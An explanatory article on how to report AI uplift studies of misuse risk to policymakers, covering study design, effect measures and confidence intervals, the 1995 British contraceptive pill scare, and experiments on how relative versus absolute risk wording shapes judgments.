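# How to report to policymakers that an AI model makes misuse more likely to succeed

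## What an uplift result is and the numbers used to state it

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers run these studies mostly on dangerous subjects, especially biological weapons. They worry that a model could enable people to carry out attacks they could not have managed before. The company executives, officials and legislators who receive the results seldom see the data, only a sentence containing a phrase like "2.5 times" or "no significant difference". Researchers can often describe the same data in several ways that are all true but leave readers with very different impressions.

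### How an uplift study works

The design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people, split them at random into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the AI model, while the control group works without it, usually with ordinary internet search. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in results too large for chance to explain comes from the model.

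*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study that used the design in its simplest form. The researchers asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to insert foreign DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and make the bacteria produce a protein. None had laboratory experience. Five, the control group, had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. On the first attempt, one control participant and three model users finished all three days of work. After a second attempt, with some expert advice for people who were stuck, three control participants and four model users had finished. A final chemical analysis found the protein in samples from two control participants and three model users. Depending on the outcome chosen, the success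 rate with the model was therefore three times as high as the control group's, a third higher, or half higher. With only ten participants, none of these figures is firm, and the researchers said only that the results were consistent with uplift.

An uplift result depends as much on the comparison group as on the outcome measured. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam, the company's new model, ten used Kimi K3, a rival model that was already available, and nobody worked without a model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, a ratio of more than 16. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total. The company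 concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial could not measure uplift directly because it had no unassisted group. The zeros are some evidence for the company's conclusion, since someone who scores zero with a model's help has gained nothing from it on that test, but ten people per model is very few.

A benchmark is a different kind of test, a fixed set of questions that the model answers by itself. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, Beam answered 52% of the questions correctly and human experts answered 21.1%. Reflection AI cautions that this does not directly show how much the model would improve a user's laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), supports this caution. It reports that an earlier model scored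 43.8% on the same test, against 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. It also reports a randomized trial with 153 participants, in which access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Both findings can be true because a model can have knowledge that a beginner fails to ask for or cannot apply in the laboratory.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an uplift study also run the model alone on the task. Researchers can then tell whether the people and the model achieved something together or the people only passed on what the model wrote.

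### The dispute over the word

Researchers do not agree on what "uplift" means, or on whether to use the word at all. Romero-Severson and colleagues call it "not well defined" and hard to turn into a measurement. They propose starting with a threat model, which describes the attacker and the attacker's motive and resources. For a lone attacker who wants to cause a disturbance, the right measure may be whether the person finishes the procedure. For someone who needs a minimum quantity of a purified toxin, it would be the yield.

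*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contradictory uses of "uplift" among leading organisations. RAND, a US research institute, applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute associates it with harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses it, and when it does, it means changes between versions of a model, with no human participants. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a primary term because it presupposes an improvement, and prefer "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative.

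Some evidence supports that objection. At Los Alamos, some participants found that o1's long answers slowed them down, and in preliminary runs another version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. In a much larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They measured separately how far a pre-release model helped people write a plan from scratch and how far it helped them improve a plan they already had. In at least one of the four domains, the two effects were statistically significant and went in opposite directions, which a single uplift figure for the model would have hidden.

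Uplift is the difference between what people achieve at a task with an AI model and what similar people achieve without one. The difference can be positive or negative. The word is now too common in company policies to avoid, and this neutral definition removes most of the difficulty with using it.

### The measures

Suppose a study has 100 people in each group, and 4 succeed without the model and 8 succeed with it. The baseline rate, p₀, is 4%, and the rate with the model, p₁, is 8%. Statisticians call either rate a "risk", even when the outcome is welcome. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023), a chapter of a standard handbook for medical reviews, divides the measures that compare two such rates into differences and ratios.

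The **risk difference** is p₁ − p₀, which here is 8% − 4% = 4 percentage points. The word "points" is necessary because a 4 *percent* rise from a 4% baseline would reach only 4.16%.

The **risk ratio** is p₁ / p₀, which here is 8% / 4% = 2. "Doubled", "twice as likely" and "a 100% increase" all mean a risk ratio of 2.

**Odds ratio** = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]. Odds compare successes with failures, so here the odds are 8 to 92 with the model and 4 to 96 without it, and the ratio is about 2.1. This is close to the risk ratio of 2 only because success is rare. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives a medical case in which 85% of patients survive with a drug and 70% without it. The odds ratio is 2.4 and the risk ratio is 1.2, so a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the risk ratio will believe that the drug makes survival 2.4 times as likely.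 Readers of uplift studies can make the same mistake, because logistic regression, which is often used to adjust results for differences between participants, produces odds ratios.

A **natural frequency** is a count out of a fixed number of people. Here, 4 in 100 people succeed without the model and 8 in 100 succeed with it, a difference of 4 successes per 100 attempts. The reader can work out both the ratio and the difference from these counts, but can't recover the counts from either one alone.

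The same doubling looks quite different at other baseline rates:

| Measure | 1 in 100 rises to 2 in 100 | 4 in 100 rises to 8 in 100 | 40 in 100 rises to 80 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risk difference | 1 point | 4 points | 40 points |
| Odds ratio | 2.0 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Extra successes per 100 attempts | 1 | 4 | 40 |

All these figures are estimates from a limited number of people, and a **confidence interval** shows how uncertain they are. It gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. More exactly, if researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With n₁ people in the model group and n₀ in the control group, of whom a and c succeed, the usual approximate formulas are:

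- for the difference: (p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]
- for the ratio: exp{ln(p₁/p₀) ± 1.96 × √[1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀]}

In the invented study, the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +11 percentage points, and the interval for the ratio from about 0.6 to 6.4. The data are therefore consistent with a model that makes success less likely and with one that makes it about six times as likely. The first interval includes 0 and the second includes 1, the values that mean no effect, so researchers would normally report "no statistically significant difference". With 1,000 people in each group and the same two success rates, the ratio's interval would shrink to about 1.4 to 2.9, and the researchers would report a statistically significant doubling.

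### Exaggeration and understatement

A framing effect is a difference in judgment that comes from presenting the same facts in different ways. A distortion is a judgment that readers form because of the presentation and would not form if they understood the full result. If officials who read "the model doubles success" favour restrictions more often than officials who read "4 more successes per 100 attempts", that is a framing effect. At least one group would have judged differently with other wording, but we can't tell from this which group has the distorted view.

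An accurate statement can make a risk seem larger or smaller than the evidence supports. *What's the Risk*, a medical primer, compares a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with a rise from 45% to 90%. The risk ratio is 2 in both cases, and on its own it exaggerates the small change and can understate the large one. In the invented study, "the model doubled the success rate" is accurate, but it may alarm readers who aren't told that 92 of 100 people with the model failed. "No significant difference" is also accurate and may reassure readers if the report omits that the data also fit a sixfold increase.

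The ratio is useful alongside the two success rates, but it cannot replace them. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that it should be the primary measure of harmful uplift because people without technical training can understand "five times" and a number without units allows comparison between tasks scored in different ways. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made an impossible task possible. This warning is crude because the ratio is infinite whether successes rise from 0 to 1 in 100 or from 0 to 100 in 100. A control group of 100 with no successes is also compatible with a true baseline rate of up to about 3%, so the task may have been possible without the model. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing uplift estimates directly between studies, because the studies range from written tests to laboratory work.

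The risk difference is not neutral either. "Only 4 percentage points" sounds minor, but it would not be minor for a weapon that could kill thousands. Choosing between the two measures also brings in an assumption when someone applies the result to other people. Suppose real attackers would succeed 0.1% of the time without the model, rather than the 4% in the test. The model would raise their success rate to 0.2% if the ratio carries over, but to 4.1%, about twenty times as high, if the difference does. The invented study gives no reason to prefer either assumption. Chan and colleagues make the related point that governments and groups with similar resources may gain little in relative terms because they are already capable, yet even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

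### What a policymaker has to decide

Decisions about whether a company should release a model and what safeguards to require may rest on an uplift result. For a release decision, the relevant comparison may be with models that anyone can already obtain, which is why Reflection AI tested Beam against Kimi K3. In 2025, several companies released models with stronger safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Such precautionary decisions depend more on the upper end of the interval than on the best estimate.

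Laws and company policies need a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a developer's policy that sets its threshold at "material uplift" without defining "material". Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if an improvement on any of the expert ratings was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological domain met this definition. The developers then added training data and content filters aimed at that weakness, and on retesting the model no longer exceeded the limits. The one-tenth figure is a judgment about what matters, and a legislature could reasonably choose another. The last kind of decision is about spending, for example on screening orders for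 synthetic DNA. It depends on how many additional attacks the money might prevent, which can't be calculated from a ratio alone.

For all four, a success rate in a test is not a probability of harm. Nobody carried out the plans in the Amazon study, so the experts' ratings of the plans' chances were projections. Participants in these studies are volunteers, and they usually attempt a safe substitute or one stage of a longer process. Several further steps separate their success from a real attack, beginning with whether anyone tries. If a model adds four successes per 100 attempts, it adds two when 50 people make the attempt and none when nobody does.

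## The 1995 contraceptive pill warning in Britain

The best-known case of an accurate "doubling" that misled people comes from medicine. On 18 October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, an expert panel that advised the British government, wrote to doctors and pharmacists about "third-generation" contraceptive pills. These pills contain one of two newer hormones, desogestrel or gestodene. About 1.5 million women in Britain, half of all pill users, took them. The committee warned that three unpublished studies indicated "around a twofold increase" in the risk of blood clots in the veins, compared with older pills. Such clots can travel to the lungs and kill. Many women changed pills or stopped taking them, and abortions rose the following year. The lesson usually drawn, that the committee should have given absolute figures and not just a ratio, is only partly right.

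### The figures behind "twofold"

The Medicines Control Agency, the regulator that the committee advised, already had absolute figures. Its estimates as of 13 October 1995 were about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on older pills containing the hormone levonorgestrel, and about 30 per 100,000 on third-generation pills, according to a minister's written answer in Parliament's official record (Hansard, 1996). These rates are roughly 1 in 7,000 and 2 in 7,000, the figures people usually give when they retell the case. In a later debate, the MP Jeremy Bray put the rate for women not taking the pill at 5 per 100,000 (Hansard, 1996). Stephen Dorrell, the Health Secretary, told MPs that pregnancy carried almost exactly twice the risk of the newer pills (Hansard, 1995).

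| Situation | Clots a year per 100,000 women | Clots a year per 7,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Not pregnant and not on the pill | 5 | 0.35 |
| Older pills | 15 | 1 |
| Third-generation pills | 30 | 2 |
| Pregnancy | 60 | 4 |

The risk ratio between the two kinds of pill is 2, and the risk difference is 15 per 100,000, or 0.015 percentage points. About 2 in 100 clots were fatal, so taking a newer pill added about 3 in a million to a woman's yearly risk of death. *The Social Amplification of Risk and the Hazard Sequence* (Barnett and Breakwell, 2003), which studies the episode using interviews and press coverage, points out that the committee gave no absolute risk for the newer pills. The committee also left out the chance of dying from a clot and the risk in pregnancy.

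The same difference looked larger from the regulator's side. Ministers estimated, according to Hansard (1995), that following the committee's advice would prevent 100 to 150 clots and about two deaths a year. (Multiplying the rates by 1.5 million users gives 225 clots, so officials may have assumed that some women would stay on the newer pills.)

Whether the studies showed an "increase" at all depended on the comparison. Simon Hughes, another MP, argued in the 1996 debate that doctors had long assumed about 30 clots per 100,000 for all contraceptive pills. If so, the studies had found nothing new about third-generation pills and had shown that older pills were half as risky as people thought, which he called good news. Bray answered that the difference between the two kinds was new. A woman choosing between pills needed to know about it, but one who had already accepted the old estimate had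 no reason to think her pill had become more dangerous.

### From the regulator to the newspapers

Ministers accepted the committee's advice on Monday 16 October. On Wednesday afternoon the agency began sending 190,000 letters by first-class mail. It planned to tell the press on Thursday afternoon, when it expected most doctors to have heard by letter, fax or electronic message. But broadcasters began calling at about 9 that morning. According to an article by the government's Chief Medical Officer, *Anatomy of a Pill scare* (Calman, 1995), one of the letter's recipients had apparently told them about it. The agency moved the announcement up to midday, and the story led patients to call before many doctors knew about it.

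Some doctors received their letters on Friday and others after the weekend. In *Pill scare* (Barry, 1995), a letter to a newspaper, a family doctor in Swindon described hearing the news from the media first. His practice had about 360 women on the pills concerned and would have needed 90 extra appointments a week to see them all within four weeks. Even doctors who had the letter could not check the evidence because the studies were still unpublished, as Guillebaud (1995) noted in *Advising women on which pill to take*.

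Newspapers repeated the ratio. Hunt, in *Women still haunted by the risk factor*, reported that the pills carried twice the risk of clots but gave no baseline rate, and she named young women who had died. She also listed the brands and printed the official advice that women keep taking them until they could discuss a change with a doctor. Bray thought the general press had done an excellent job of passing on this advice. Dorrell said the public announcement had included the comparison with pregnancy, so some of the context missing from the letter reached the public.

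Experts then disagreed in public, so women who had just heard that their risk had doubled now heard that it might not have. Professor Spitzer, who had led one of the three studies, told a press conference in London that the committee had misinterpreted his work. The manufacturers wrote to doctors that the committee had acted too early.

### What women did

Most women switched pills rather than stopping. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (Martin, Hilton and Kerry, 1997) examined prescriptions at 100 general practices. Within six months, the share of pill users on third-generation brands fell from 53.4% to 18.1%, and the share on second-generation brands rose from 20.1% to 48.4%. The proportion of women aged 16 to 50 with a prescription for any pill fell by only 3.5%. Women on the pill in October were no more likely to have stopped six months later than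 women on the pill a year earlier.

Early surveys gave a worse impression. Hughes told Parliament that 12% of users at one Oxfordshire practice had stopped taking the pill on the day of the warning. Both results could be right if some women stopped for only a few weeks, which is long enough to become pregnant.

The number of abortions in England and Wales had been falling since 1991, but in 1996 it was 8% higher than in 1995. This compares one year with the year before, with no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the warning from the effects of anything else that changed. Barnett and Breakwell call the effects on pregnancies and abortions "unproveable".

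There are still good reasons to think that the warning caused some of the rise. Hughes quoted a Bristol doctor who knew of at least 56 women who had abortions after stopping the pill out of fear. Stewart-Brown (1996), in *The risks of telling all*, writes that the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a charity that provides abortions, reported 800 more abortions than usual. She also cites Dutch research on a scare in 1977, after which abortions rose by 22% and births by 6%. Even the small fall in prescriptions could easily have led to thousands of unplanned pregnancies. About 3 million British women were on the pill, so if the number of users fell in proportion to prescriptions, by 3.5%, roughly 100,000 women would have stopped. Martin and colleagues also warned that women can become pregnant if they switch pills incorrectly.

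However, abortion numbers stayed high for several years, and the longer a rise lasts, the less likely it is that a single letter caused all of it. The warning very probably caused extra abortions, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how many.

The warning also added to the health service's work and expenses. Barnett and Breakwell cite an estimate that more than half of all pill users sought urgent medical advice and that the average consultation took twice as long. The agency spent over £90,000 on a second letter to doctors, in addition to whatever the extra abortions and births cost.

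Women who stopped the pill and became pregnant raised their risk of the clots they wanted to avoid, as accounts of the scare often note, but these pregnancies had little effect on the national total. At 60 clots per 100,000 pregnancies, even 10,000 extra pregnancies would produce about six clots, far fewer than the 100 to 150 that ministers hoped to prevent. The main harm of the warning was unwanted pregnancy. If the committee was right about the pills, the warning probably reduced clots. *CSM should rethink its approach for such announcements* (Stewart-Brown and Pyper, 1996) quotes an estimate by the epidemiologist Klim McPherson that announcing the results before publication prevented 80 clots and saved one life.

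### Whether the clot finding held up

"Twofold" was a fair summary of the three studies' results, but it left out how uncertain they were. Medsafe (1998), New Zealand's medicines regulator, lists risk ratios of 2.6, 2.2 and 1.5, with confidence intervals that together run from 1.0 to 4.8. None of the studies assigned pills at random, so doctors may, for example, have given the newer pills, which companies had promoted as safer, to women who were already more likely to develop clots.

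The dispute reached the High Court in 2002, when women who had suffered clots, and relatives of women who had died, sued the manufacturers. The court had to decide whether the risk ratio (RR) between the newer and older pills was more than 2. The share of clots among users of the newer pills that would not have happened on the older ones is (RR − 1) / RR. This share is half at a ratio of 2, so the newer pill is more likely than not to have caused a particular woman's clot only if the ratio is above 2. CMS Law-Now's *XYZ & Others v Schering Healthcare, Organon and Wyeth* (2002), a law firm's summary, explains that the judge preferred an analysis showing no difference between the pills, so the women lost. He added that he would otherwise have put the ratio at 1.7, which gives a share of 41%, so they would still have lost.

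Medical authorities did not adopt the judge's view that there was no difference. GPnotebook's *Oral contraceptives and thromboembolism*, a reference page for British doctors, gives 15 clots per 100,000 for levonorgestrel pills and 25 for the newer ones, again a ratio of about 1.7. Research funding may explain part of the disagreement. According to *A Tale as Old as Time* (2026), by the end of 1998 three major studies without industry sponsorship had found a higher risk and three sponsored studies had not.

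The ratio has therefore held up fairly well, though it may be somewhat below 2, but the absolute figures have changed more. European label wording in EMA's *Combined hormonal contraceptives Article 31 referral* gives a yearly risk of about 2 in 10,000 for women not on the pill and 6 to 12 in 10,000 for women on it. These rates are about four times the British figures of 1995. The committee would have given women a better sense of scale by telling them "2 in 7,000", but by later estimates that number was much too low.

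### Whether absolute figures would have been enough

Dorrell defended the warning by saying that the government had to share safety information as soon as it had it. He told MPs that he could not carry on "a cosy correspondence with 190,000 health professionals" and that any delay would have looked like a cover-up. Calman thought such leaks were unavoidable. Scotland's chief medical officer disagreed, calling the episode a "fiasco" and the decision too hurried. Once broadcasters had the story, the agency had little choice but to speak. However, the need for speed does not explain why the letter left out two numbers that the agency already had.

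Later warnings suggest that a ratio on its own does not cause a panic. In December 1997 newspapers reported that pill users were 2.9 times as likely to have a stroke, a larger ratio than in 1995, yet Barnett and Breakwell found little public reaction. There was no sign of wider anxiety in June 1996 either, when the committee told doctors about a small increase in breast cancer and a newspaper leaked the story under the headline "Pill users face 10 year tumour risk". That time the committee had sent doctors information for patients and recommended no change in prescribing. The comparison with 1995 is imperfect, because many of the women most easily alarmed may already have given up the pill by then.

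In 1995, by contrast, the committee wanted most women on the newer pills to change brands, so more than a million women needed to see a doctor within weeks. Absolute figures would not have removed that need. Doctors received practical guidance in the second letter, eight days after the first. In the meantime, Hughes said, some doctors told women to stop in the middle of a cycle and others told them to switch immediately. Absolute figures would have helped doctors calm worried patients, and might also have led the committee to ask whether preventing 15 clots per 100,000 women a year justified such urgency.

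People can also misreport absolute figures. In an article calling for better communication of risk, Stewart-Brown gave the rate for the newer pills as 1.5 per 10,000, half the official estimate.

The case cannot show how much of the harm came from the ratio and how much from the haste, the missing guidance and the public quarrel, because nobody can observe what would have happened in October 1995 with a better letter. Isolating the effect of the format requires experiments that change only the format.

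### What carries over to AI misuse

A finding that an AI model doubles the success rate at a dangerous task would resemble the pill warning in several ways. The baseline rate may be very low, as it was for clots. Officials may have to act before outside researchers can check the data, and journalists are likely to report only the ratio. Overreaction does harm here too, since restricting a model also takes it away from people who use it for legitimate work.

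The comparison fails because the victims of a biological attack have no part in the decision to release a model. A woman choosing a pill decides mostly about her own body, and she can reasonably accept an extra 15 chances in 100,000 of a clot for a pill that suits her. A small risk difference that would rightly reassure a patient may therefore not reassure a minister. Officials in 1995 also knew how many women took the pills and how often clots occurred in ordinary life, so they could estimate how many clots the change would prevent. Uplift studies do not provide equivalent figures for attacks.

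## Experiments in which doctors and patients saw the same result in different formats

To isolate the effect of format, researchers write one medical result in several ways and randomly assign each person to read one version. Uplift studies use the same design, but they vary access to a model instead of the wording.

Nearly all of these experiments concern treatments. Participants learn how much a drug lowers a risk and say whether they would take it. For treatments, the relative measure is usually the *relative risk reduction*, the percentage by which the risk falls. A fall from 4% to 2%, for example, is a 50% reduction. An uplift result describes an increase in a harm, so the few experiments on added harms are especially useful here.

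### The Norwegian trial on statins

One trial also tested whether people's choices matched what they cared about. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) recruited 2,978 adults online, mostly in the United States and Norway. Participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and that a doctor had offered them statins, which lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of coronary heart disease. They would have to take a pill every day and pay $50 a month. Before seeing how well the pills worked, participants rated from 0 to 100 how bad it would be to get heart disease, to pay for the pills and to take one every day.

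The researchers then showed each person one of six descriptions of the same benefit, a 30% reduction in ten-year risk, from 6% to about 4%. One description was the *number needed to treat*, the number of people who must take a drug for one of them to benefit. It equals 1 divided by the risk difference, which here is between 50 and 60. Another was the total number of tablets taken to prevent one case.

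| Description of the benefit | Chose statins | Said they understood it well | Preferred it after seeing all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | 74% | 78% | 30% |
| Risk difference | 51% | 73% | 5% |
| Two rates, as percentages | 53% | 78% | 20% |
| Two rates, as natural frequencies | 52% | 86% | 31% |
| Number needed to treat | 55% | 76% | 10% |
| Tablets needed to take | 55% | 75% | 3% |

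The five absolute descriptions led to almost the same choices, but the relative one raised the share choosing statins by about 20 percentage points. The trial report gives an odds ratio of 2.4 for this comparison (confidence interval 1.8 to 3.2). The risk ratio is only about 1.4 (74% versus 53%).

The researchers scored each person's values by taking their rating for heart disease and subtracting their ratings for cost and for the daily pill. In every group, people with higher scores chose statins more often, so people took their values into account whichever description they saw. But the relative figure raised the share choosing statins at every score. In the researchers' model, someone at the 25th percentile of scores, who minded heart disease about as much as the burden of the pills, had a 66% chance of accepting statins after reading the relative figure. Someone at the 75th percentile,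 who minded heart disease far more, had a 63% chance after reading an absolute one. The wording therefore affected choices about as much as a large difference in values.

The participants were unusually well educated (63% had at least 17 years of education) and chose an imaginary treatment. The trial also enrolled far fewer people than planned, although the six groups were similar and the main difference is much too large to be due to chance.

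### An added risk of cancer

Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, tested the effect of format when the result is an increase in harm. In the summer of 1997, interviewers telephoned 952 randomly selected adults in Michigan. They asked each person to imagine a friend who was very likely to get a crippling bone disease and whose doctor had offered a daily medicine that would greatly reduce her risk. About 67% said they would recommend the medicine, 22% would advise against it and 11% did not know.

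The interviewers then added one of four facts, chosen at random. Some people heard that the medicine would "double her risk of breast cancer", and others that it would raise this risk "from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000". The other two versions said the medicine would also lower the risk of heart disease, either "by more than half" or "from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500".

The word "double" cut the share recommending the medicine by more than two-thirds, to below about 22%. The version with numbers also cut it, but by significantly less. For heart disease, the wording made no difference.

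In the last round, each person heard about the other disease. When both facts were given in relative terms, most people still advised against the medicine, about as many as when they had heard only that it doubled the cancer risk. When both were given in absolute terms, twice as many recommended it, and the sample split evenly. The medicine got the most recommendations, nearly as many as at the start, when the cancer risk was absolute and the heart benefit relative, which is the mixture a seller would choose.

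Hembroff and colleagues' explanation is that people who hear "double" without a baseline have to supply the starting risk from memory. If people already knew roughly how common heart disease is, they learned little from the numbers. For breast cancer, they seem to have imagined a risk far above 1 in 10,000, and they changed their minds when they heard the figure.

The researchers conclude that relative wording led people into irrational decisions, which absolute wording corrected, but their scenario weakens this conclusion. A woman in the United States has roughly a 1 in 8 lifetime chance of developing breast cancer, so a medicine that really doubled that risk would be a bad choice for many women. People who were put off by "double" may have been using a better baseline than the invented one. The experiment shows that people who hear only a ratio react to a baseline of their own, which may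 be too high or too low. Most readers of an uplift result have no idea how often novices succeed at a laboratory task without a model, so their guesses could be much further off.

### Whether people notice the size of a ratio

In *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008) found surprisingly little sign that people who see only a relative figure react more strongly to a large one than to a small one. Interviewers visited 1,519 Danes aged 40 or over and described a drug that would reduce their three-year risk of a heart attack by 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60%, chosen at random. Half the participants were also told the baseline risk, an average of 10 heart attack deaths within three years per 1,000 patients like them.

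The researchers designed the study to detect a rise in acceptance from 40% for the weakest drug to 75% for the strongest. Among people who heard the baseline, acceptance rose only from 50% to 64%. Among those who did not, acceptance was 48% for a 10% reduction, 66% for a 20% reduction and 57% for a 60% reduction, with no significant trend. Yet 76% of participants said the size of the effect was not difficult to understand, and those people were more likely to accept the drug however large or small its effect.

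Stating the baseline risk barely helped, although people could use it to work out that the weakest drug would prevent about 1 death per 1,000 patients and the strongest about 6. Perhaps few people did the multiplication. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that everyone was told their risk was "slightly increased", which may have suggested a risk of about 1% anyway. Readers who respond to "reduces your risk" and ignore the percentage may also respond to "increases success" and treat ratios of 1.3 and 2.5 as roughly the same. The study doesn't show that this happens with harms, but it is a reason to doubt that a ratio alone gives people even a rough sense of scale.

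### What the reviews found

A 2007 meta-analysis combined 31 experiments on patients and health professionals. People judged treatments more favourably when they read relative figures than when they read risk differences or numbers needed to treat, but the size of the effect varied a lot. The effect seemed smaller among doctors, though most of that gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences in study design, mainly the exact words each study used for "relative" and "absolute".

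Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011), in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, reviewed 35 studies with 83 comparisons for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They too found that people tend to see relative reductions as larger and more persuasive than absolute ones, with no difference between professionals and consumers. None of the comparisons measured what people actually did. *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format of the Summary-of-Findings tables*, a later trial plan by some of the same researchers, adds that people understood relative and absolute reductions equally well, and both better than the number needed to treat. So people don't find relative reductions more persuasive simply because they fail to understand absolute ones.

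The most recent and detailed review is the Making Numbers Meaningful project, which covers experiments on patients and the public but not professionals. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) report its results on differences between two probabilities in a pair of articles titled *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format*. Part 1 covers understanding, with 53 findings from 35 studies, and Part 2 covers impressions and choices, with 205 findings from 101 studies. Two reviewers scored each finding's credibility from 1 to 10. Evidence counts as strong if there are at least two credible findings, at least one of them is highly credible, and nearly all of them agree. It counts as insufficient if findings conflict or are too few.

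The table gives the grades that matter most for an uplift result. "Choice" nearly always means what people said they would do.

| Format, and what researchers compared it with | Understanding | Perceived size | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative figure, with the two rates | Easier to pick the largest of several effects, harder to work out the absolute difference (both weak) | Larger (strong) | Stronger response (strong) |
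| Baseline plus the increase, with the two rates | No graded comparison | Less concern (moderate) | No graded comparison |
| Counts per 100, with percentages or "1 in X" | Easier to calculate differences (strong) | No graded comparison | Unclear (insufficient) |
| Number needed to treat, with more familiar formats | Unclear (insufficient) | No graded comparison | Weaker response (strong) |
| Picture of the affected people only, with a picture of everyone | Harder to calculate differences (weak) | Larger (strong) | Stronger response (strong) |
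| Picture of everyone plus numbers, with numbers alone | Easier to calculate differences (strong) | No change (moderate) | Stronger response (moderate) |
| Benefit as fewer bad outcomes, with more good outcomes | Easier to pick the best option (weak) | No graded comparison | Stronger response (strong) |

The reviewers gave the Michigan experiment a low credibility score and left it out of the grades, saying it lacked tests of statistical significance. That seems harsh, since Hembroff and colleagues do report a regression in which the wording of the cancer risk had a significant effect. Without the experiment, the grades for relative figures rest mostly on evidence about benefits.

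Neither article found any experiment on how showing uncertainty affects people's judgment of a difference. This literature therefore doesn't show whether a confidence interval makes readers more cautious, less worried or merely confused, even though the interval is often the most important part of an uplift result.

### Relative figures and absolute figures

Benda and colleagues graded 17 findings on choice. In 14 of them, people responded more strongly to a relative figure than to the two rates or the difference between them. In an older experiment that Hembroff and colleagues cite, 88% of patients were willing to take a cholesterol drug after reading a relative figure, compared with 42% after reading an absolute one.

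Adding the baseline does not cancel this effect. In one highly credible experiment, people who read both rates thought a treatment was more effective if they also read the relative reduction. Many of the findings on choice also come from studies that gave the relative figure alongside other statistics. A sentence such as "success rose from 4% to 8%, a doubling" gives readers everything they need, but it will probably worry them more than the same sentence without "a doubling".

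Absolute figures for a harm can also cause more or less worry depending on their format. In two experiments on a drug's side effects, people worried less when they read the baseline and the increase than when they read two totals. In an example similar to those Benda and colleagues use, "3 more people out of 100", on top of a baseline of 10, causes less concern than "13 out of 100" beside "10 out of 100". *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, notes that the first version emphasises how small the change is in relation to the whole. Readers would presumably also worry less about an uplift result given as "4 more successes per 100 attempts" than as "8 in 100, compared with 4 in 100".

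Leaving out numbers can also change how large a risk seems. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70 with varying levels of health literacy*, an experiment on treatments after breast cancer, women who saw no probabilities for hormone treatment rated the risk at 7.3 on average, compared with 6.4 among women who saw the probabilities as a picture. The format had no significant effect on which treatment they said they would choose, so a change in how large a risk seems doesn't always lead to a different decision.

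### Natural frequencies and "1 in X"

Much of the strong reputation of natural frequencies comes from a different problem. In the best-known experiments, people judge how likely a patient is to be ill after a positive test, which requires combining the disease's frequency with the test's error rates. *Communicating study results to our patients* describes one in which 1 of 24 doctors answered correctly from probabilities and 16 of 24 from natural frequencies. A larger and more recent trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, compared natural frequencies with odds. Most of the 329 answers from medical and psychology students were wrong in both formats, with 36% correct using natural frequencies and 22% using odds.

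Because of this history, Making Numbers Meaningful uses "natural frequency" only for linked counts in problems about tests, and calls a plain "8 in 100" a rate. The evidence for rates is narrower. Four of five findings show that people calculate differences more accurately from rates than from percentages or "1 in X". However, one large, highly credible study found that people answered questions about a table of drug effects better when it contained percentages. The case for reporting an uplift result as counts is that readers can easily check the difference themselves, and that no other format in the statin trial had more people say they understood it well.

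The denominator can also matter. In one experiment, participants were less concerned about rarer side effects when they saw the rates per 100 people rather than per 1,000, but another experiment found no difference. A writer who switches from "4 in 100" to "40 in 1,000" may therefore unintentionally change how worrying a risk seems.

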